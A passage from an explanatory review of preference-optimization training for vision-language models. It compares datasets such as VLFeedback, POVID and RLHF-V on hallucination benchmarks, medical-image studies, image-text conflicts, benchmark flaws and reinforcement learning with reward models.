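VLFeedback's rankings helped most with open questions, POVID's inserted errors helped most with yes/no questions about objects and with coverage, and RLHF-V's corrections reduced hallucination the most. RLHF-V also lowered the other scores the most.

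More data from the same source mostly pushed the model further in the same direction. Training on the full VLFeedback dataset raised the LLaVA-Bench score by almost 10 points and lowered the POPE score by almost 5, while training on 5,000 of its examples changed both only slightly. The full POVID dataset gave better results than the full VLFeedback on MMHal-V, but not when the two datasets were the same size.

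Small differences in the table mean little. On MMHal-V, two or three differently graded answers can produce a gap of 0.1. In another comparison by Amirloo and colleagues, the untrained model scores 78.96 on LLaVA-Bench instead of 80.85. They also searched over learning rates, numbers of epochs and other settings and reported the best results, which can make a method look slightly better than it is.

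### Changing one part of the pair

The three datasets also differ in their questions, images and writers. To isolate the effect of the rejected answers, Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 examples from VLFeedback and replaced each rejected answer with an altered copy of the chosen one. They gave GPT-4 the question and the chosen answer, but not the image, and instructed it to make changes that nobody could recognize as wrong from the text alone.

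They then varied the other parts of the pairs. They took the questions from LLaVA-Instruct, which LLaVA-1.6 had already seen in training, and limited the chosen answers to those by GPT-4V or those by the older LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Questions | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Several models | Ranked lower by GPT-4V | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.0% |
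| Varied | Several models | Altered by GPT-4 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Several models | Altered by GPT-4 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 | 70.4% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | GPT-4V | Altered by GPT-4 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 | 69.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Altered by GPT-4 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 | 70.1% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for text corruption. Training on altered answers reduced hallucination more than training on ranked ones. It also improved the answers to open questions, and the descriptions still mentioned as many objects. However, the score on MM-Vet, which tests knowledge and reasoning about images, fell by 5 points.

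Amirloo and colleagues suspect that preference datasets lack the specialized knowledge that MM-Vet requires. That may explain why none of the datasets improved the score, but it doesn't explain this loss, because both versions draw on the same varied questions and top-ranked answers. Unless the loss is noise, something about the altered answers must have caused it.

Changing the questions affected MMHal-V scores as much as changing the rejected answers did. Which model wrote the chosen answers mattered less. Answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one in training, worked at least as well as GPT-4V's. However, GPT-4V had ranked all of these answers first, so they were LLaVA-1.5-7B's best rather than a typical sample.

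Some of the harm that seems to come from POVID's pairs also depends on the loss function. Amirloo and colleagues trained on the full POVID data but replaced DPO with IPO, a related method that also learns from fixed pairs. The model kept its MM-Vet score, at 43.99, and scored 82.34 on LLaVA-Bench. Its hallucination score was about the same as with DPO.

### The same datasets on an older model

Zhou and colleagues had earlier compared preference datasets on LLaVA-1.5-7B. POVID reduced the share of captions with an absent object the most, as described above. On other tests the differences were smaller. The last column is the part of LLaVA-Bench that asks for detailed descriptions:

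| Training data | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.90 | 2.42 | 30.5 | 63.4 | 53.4 |
| VLFeedback | 83.72 | 2.62 | 31.2 | 62.1 | 49.3 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 81.50 | 2.53 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 43.3 |
| RLHF-V | 86.20 | 2.59 | 30.9 | 65.4 | 56.1 |
| POVID, both stages | 86.90 | 2.69 | 31.8 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 31.78 percent on hallucination benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. The two CHAIR scores fell by more than half, while POPE rose by about 1 percent.

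The results for POVID's first stage alone need a correction. In the comparison of the two stages, the untrained model's scores on four general benchmarks are identical to the VLFeedback model's scores in the main comparison, which looks like a copying error. Against the untrained model's scores in the main comparison, training on GPT-4V's altered answers raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 4.1 points instead of 5.4, and raised the MM-Vet score by 0.4 points instead of lowering it by 0.3.

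Several effects reversed between the two models. Training on RLHF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's LLaVA-Bench score by 2 points but lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's by about 10. VLFeedback slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the same benchmark and greatly raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's. On MM-Vet, all the datasets slightly improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's score, but none improved LLaVA-1.6-7B's.

The two groups used different training settings, and the RLHF-V data changed between releases, so the model may not be the only cause. The model is still a plausible cause, because a corrected answer that improves on what LLaVA-1.5 would produce may be less complete than what LLaVA-1.6 already produces. A dataset's rank on one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

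### Fewer false statements, shorter answers, or better use of the image

A model can lower its hallucination score by naming fewer objects. Suppose a model names eight objects in each description, with a 5 percent chance of error on each of the first four and a 20 percent chance on each of the last four, where its confidence is lower. If the errors are independent, 67 percent of its descriptions name at least one absent object. Stopping after the fourth object lowers this to 19 percent without any improvement in object recognition, and the average number of objects named correctly falls from 7.0 to 3.8.

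Training with RLHF-V raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's MMHal-V score from 2.75 to 3.26, but the model's descriptions covered fewer of the annotated objects, and its LLaVA-Bench score fell sharply. mDPO's image pairs likewise reduced both hallucination and coverage in Bunny's descriptions.

The loss of completeness isn't an unavoidable price, as Amirloo and colleagues found when they replaced fixed pairs with online ones. In online DPO, the model in training writes two answers to each question, and a judge, here the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B, picks the better one. In a mixed version, training uses the fixed pair half the time and a new pair the other half. The images and questions stay the same:

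| Images and questions | Pairs | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 2.71 | 78.96 | 43.94 | 68.1% |
| POVID | Fixed | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.5% |
| POVID | Online | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 | 68.5% |
| POVID | Mixed | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 | 74.5% |
| RLHF-V | Fixed | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.3% |
| RLHF-V | Online | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 | 68.1% |
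| RLHF-V | Mixed | 3.16 | 78.46 | 41.10 | 67.8% |

On RLHF-V's images, online pairs gave the same hallucination score as the human corrections without reducing coverage. On POVID's images, the inserted errors raised coverage more than online pairs did, and mixing the two kept most of the benefits of both.

Online pairs need a good judge. When LLaVA-1.6-7B judged its own answers on POVID's images, MMHal-V stayed at 2.72, and MM-Vet fell to 40.73.

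POVID's results on LLaVA-1.6-7B also help address the earlier concern that its captions named fewer absent objects only because they named fewer objects overall. At least on this newer model, training on POVID's pairs made descriptions more complete. A model could produce more complete descriptions by naming more objects whether or not they were in the image, but it would then probably also answer "yes" too often on POPE, and the POPE score rose. Naming fewer objects is therefore unlikely to fully explain POVID's success.

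A third possible outcome is that the trained model uses the image better, but these benchmark scores can't establish that because neither dataset comparison includes a test with the images removed or swapped.

### Medical images

Most of the benchmarks above use everyday photographs. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine variants of DPO on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. The five datasets cover captions, written reports and questions about medical images.

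The DPO variants raised accuracy on questions by 0.3 to 3.3 percent for LLaVA-Med and by 0.5 to 4.1 percent for HuatuoGPT-Vision. But supervised fine-tuning under matched conditions, without rejected answers, produced similar gains. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of DPO may come from the additional training. On captions and reports, some variants improved some measures and worsened others, often by no more than the variation between repeated runs.

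They also found that DPO reduced severe hallucinations, so the rejected answers may help in ways that average accuracy doesn't capture. Still, many studies of DPO on everyday photographs lack a matched fine-tuning control. In studies that have one, such as the OPA-DPO experiments, fine-tuning alone accounts for much of the improvement.

Expert rankings are expensive, so developers of medical models often use an existing reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Medical reference answers tend to be short and structured, while models write longer explanations. A second medical study, *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), found that DPO on such pairs made the model copy the length of the references without becoming more accurate. Meanwhile, the share of pairs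 it ranked correctly rose, so the model would have appeared to improve steadily if judged only by its training statistics.

To see which words DPO favors, they also compared three models with the same reference model on the same correct chest X-ray reports. For each report, they recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical terms most. The DPO model came first in 14 percent of the reports, compared with the third expected if the models were equal. On the remaining words, it came first in 36 percent.

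Their own method, FIRE-MPO, came first on medical terms in 59 percent. It builds both answers from the model's own text, changes only the medically decisive words and rewards only those words. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, they compared it with DPO for Qwen3-VL-4B, a recent general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B:

| Training | Qwen3-VL-4B, closed questions | Qwen3-VL-4B, open questions | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, closed questions | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, open questions |
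|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 56.2% | 70.3% | 47.5% |
| DPO | 82.4% | 50.8% | 79.4% | 55.4% |
| FIRE-MPO | 81.3% | 60.3% | 81.3% | 61.3% |

DPO improved the general-purpose model on closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, but made it worse on open ones. The comparison doesn't include matched fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of either method's gain comes from the additional training that Kim and colleagues identified.

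FIRE-MPO also has an image-based term with a questionable label. The method adds noise over the lesion that the answer depends on, then trains the model to prefer the *wrong* answer for that damaged image. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues want to discourage correct guesses that have no visual support. But if the noise hides an opacity in the left lung, the image supports "right" no better than "left". A more accurate chosen answer would say that the finding can't be located.

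### When an image and a text disagree

A model that uses images well should weigh each piece of evidence by its content, whatever its form. Lee, Yejin Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested this by taking questions that a model answers correctly from memory and giving it two false passages with different answers, one as ordinary text and one as a picture of text. The test therefore covers written evidence, not the recognition of objects in photographs.

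They sampled three answers to each question and counted a passage as followed only if all three agreed with it. If the model follows the image in a share $I$ of the cases and the text in a share $T$, their measure of the imbalance is

$$G = 100 \times \frac{I - T}{I + T}$$

A value of 100 means that the model follows only images, and −100 that it follows only text.

Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever passage came last. Lee and colleagues then trained it with DPO on 1,834 pairs. Each had a picture of a false passage, with the true answer as the chosen one and the answer from the picture as the rejected one. The last two columns convert $G$ into the image's share of all the cases in which the model followed either passage:

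| Order | $G$ before DPO | $G$ after DPO | Image's share before | Image's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | 68.47 | 65.57 | 84% | 83% |
| Image, then text | −68.89 | −88.08 | 16% | 6% |

DPO barely reduced the model's reliance on the image when the image came last, and made the model rely even more on text when the text came last.

Averaged over both orders, the model followed the false image in 38.2 percent of cases, down from 41.1 percent. If it followed one passage or the other equally often in both orders, which was nearly true in the main experiment, then it followed the false text in about 48 percent of cases, up from 41 percent. The pairs rewarded the true answer, but the model seems to have learned to rely on text more than on pictures.

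This is unsurprising because the picture was wrong in every pair, so the model could lower the loss just by giving pictures less weight. Including pairs in which the picture is right and the text is wrong would remove that shortcut, much as swapping the labels does in SymMPO.

Supervised fine-tuning did better than DPO in the same study. It reduced the imbalance from 73.82 to 52.04 with the image last, and from −68.97 to −67.07 with the text last. But Lee and colleagues gave it 786 additional examples in which an image and a claim contradict each other, and used a higher learning rate, so the result doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is better than DPO on equal data.

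### What the benchmarks count and miss

CHAIR checks the objects in a caption against COCO's 80 object types. Trees and lamps aren't among them, so inventing one doesn't affect the score, and neither does a false color or action. Training on pairs about those 80 types therefore has an advantage on CHAIR over training on pairs, such as many of those in RLHF-V, that correct other errors.

Amirloo and colleagues examined captions scored by CHAIR and Object HalBench and found hallucinations that the benchmarks had missed. They considered both benchmarks too noisy for their comparison and reported coverage instead. The choice is understandable, but it means they didn't report the false objects in the descriptions whose coverage they measured.

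MMHal-Bench has a different weakness, because the GPT-4 judge its developers chose doesn't see the image. Amirloo and colleagues also describe the judge as text-only, but Zhou and colleagues say GPT-4V grades the answers. If Zhou and colleagues did use a judge that sees the image, their scores aren't comparable with most other MMHal-Bench scores.

When Amirloo and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's grades by hand, they disagreed with 21 of 96. In one case, the written reference answer said only that there were four people. The model said the four were a man, a woman and two children, and GPT-4 marked this as a hallucination. In another, the model invented a side view of a backpack, and GPT-4 missed it because the reference didn't describe the views in enough detail.

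A judge that can't see the image can penalize a model for correct details, which favors training data that makes answers shorter. The results for BDHS, which hides most of the image while the model writes the rejected answer, suggest that this happens. Training with BDHS made LLaVA-1.6-7B's descriptions more complete and hardly changed its score from GPT-4o, which saw the images, but its score from the text-only judge fell from 2.95 to 2.61. GPT-4o's grades are better evidence than the text-only judge's, but they are not conclusive because GPT-4o can also misread images.

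POPE has errors in its answer key. Amirloo and colleagues looked at 100 questions that their models had answered incorrectly and found the official answer wrong or disputable in about 20. In one, the key listed a picture of a truck as containing no car, though some people would count a truck as a car. If a fifth of a model's errors come from such answers, a model that scores 88 is actually right about 90 percent of the time. This may be why so many models seem to stop improving between 86 and 88, a range in which the benchmark is of little use for comparing datasets.

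### Whether reinforcement learning removes the problem

Researchers still use DPO on recent models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL in the 2026 experiments. Other research groups now train vision-language models by reinforcement learning, often with a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. The DPO experiments start from models that others have already released, so we can't tell from them which method the developers of the leading open models prefer.

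Reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the weaknesses of preference pairs if its reward model learns from the same pairs. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models for LLaVA-1.6-7B and used them with PPO and RLOO. When the reward model was trained on POVID, the language model's answers collapsed under both algorithms.

This reward model ranked 99 percent of held-out POVID pairs correctly but only 34 percent of RLHF-V's, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that it had learned to prefer unedited text, which is the chosen answer in POVID but the rejected one in RLHF-V.

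With a reward model trained on VLFeedback, training was stable but brought no clear advantage over DPO on POVID's pairs:

| Training of LLaVA-1.6-7B | MMHal-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on POVID's pairs | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.5% |
| PPO | 3.09 | 80.17 | 40.51 | 67.2% |
| RLOO | 2.72 | 78.72 | 42.25 | 64.6% |

Nor did models that earned more reward during training do better on the benchmarks.

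When the model writes all the answers and a program checks them, training no longer rewards differences between two authors' writing. The model can still earn the reward without the image whenever the question alone is enough. Ye and colleagues report that, with the images removed, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on free-form questions from ViRL39K, a training set for this kind of reinforcement learning, and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

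Ye and colleagues also used their paired pictures to test Qwen2.5-VL-3B after the shorter training runs on geometry problems. Its score for reading a value at a marked position rose by 14.3 points when training used real images and by 13.8 points when it used plain gray ones. Its score for finding a named point and reading its coordinate rose by only 1.8 points with real images, which is statistically equivalent to no change by the standard they had set in advance.

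Qwen2.5-VL-7B did somewhat better than the smaller model. Training with real images raised its score for finding named points by 3.5 points, while the change after training with gray images was too small to distinguish from zero. Larger models may therefore learn more from the images even on ordinary problems, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The remedy that worked for Ye and colleagues was the plot-reading task described earlier, which a model can't solve without looking at the image. In one pair of plots, only the lowest point moves, from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the same guess about its horizontal position can't be right for both. The training reward was almost at its maximum after 13 steps, but accuracy on more crowded plots kept rising until step 75.

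This approach works because the program that draws a plot also supplies the correct answer. Detailed descriptions of photographs have no complete answer key, so reinforcement learning on them still needs a judge, which can make the same mistakes as a judge that labels preference pairs.
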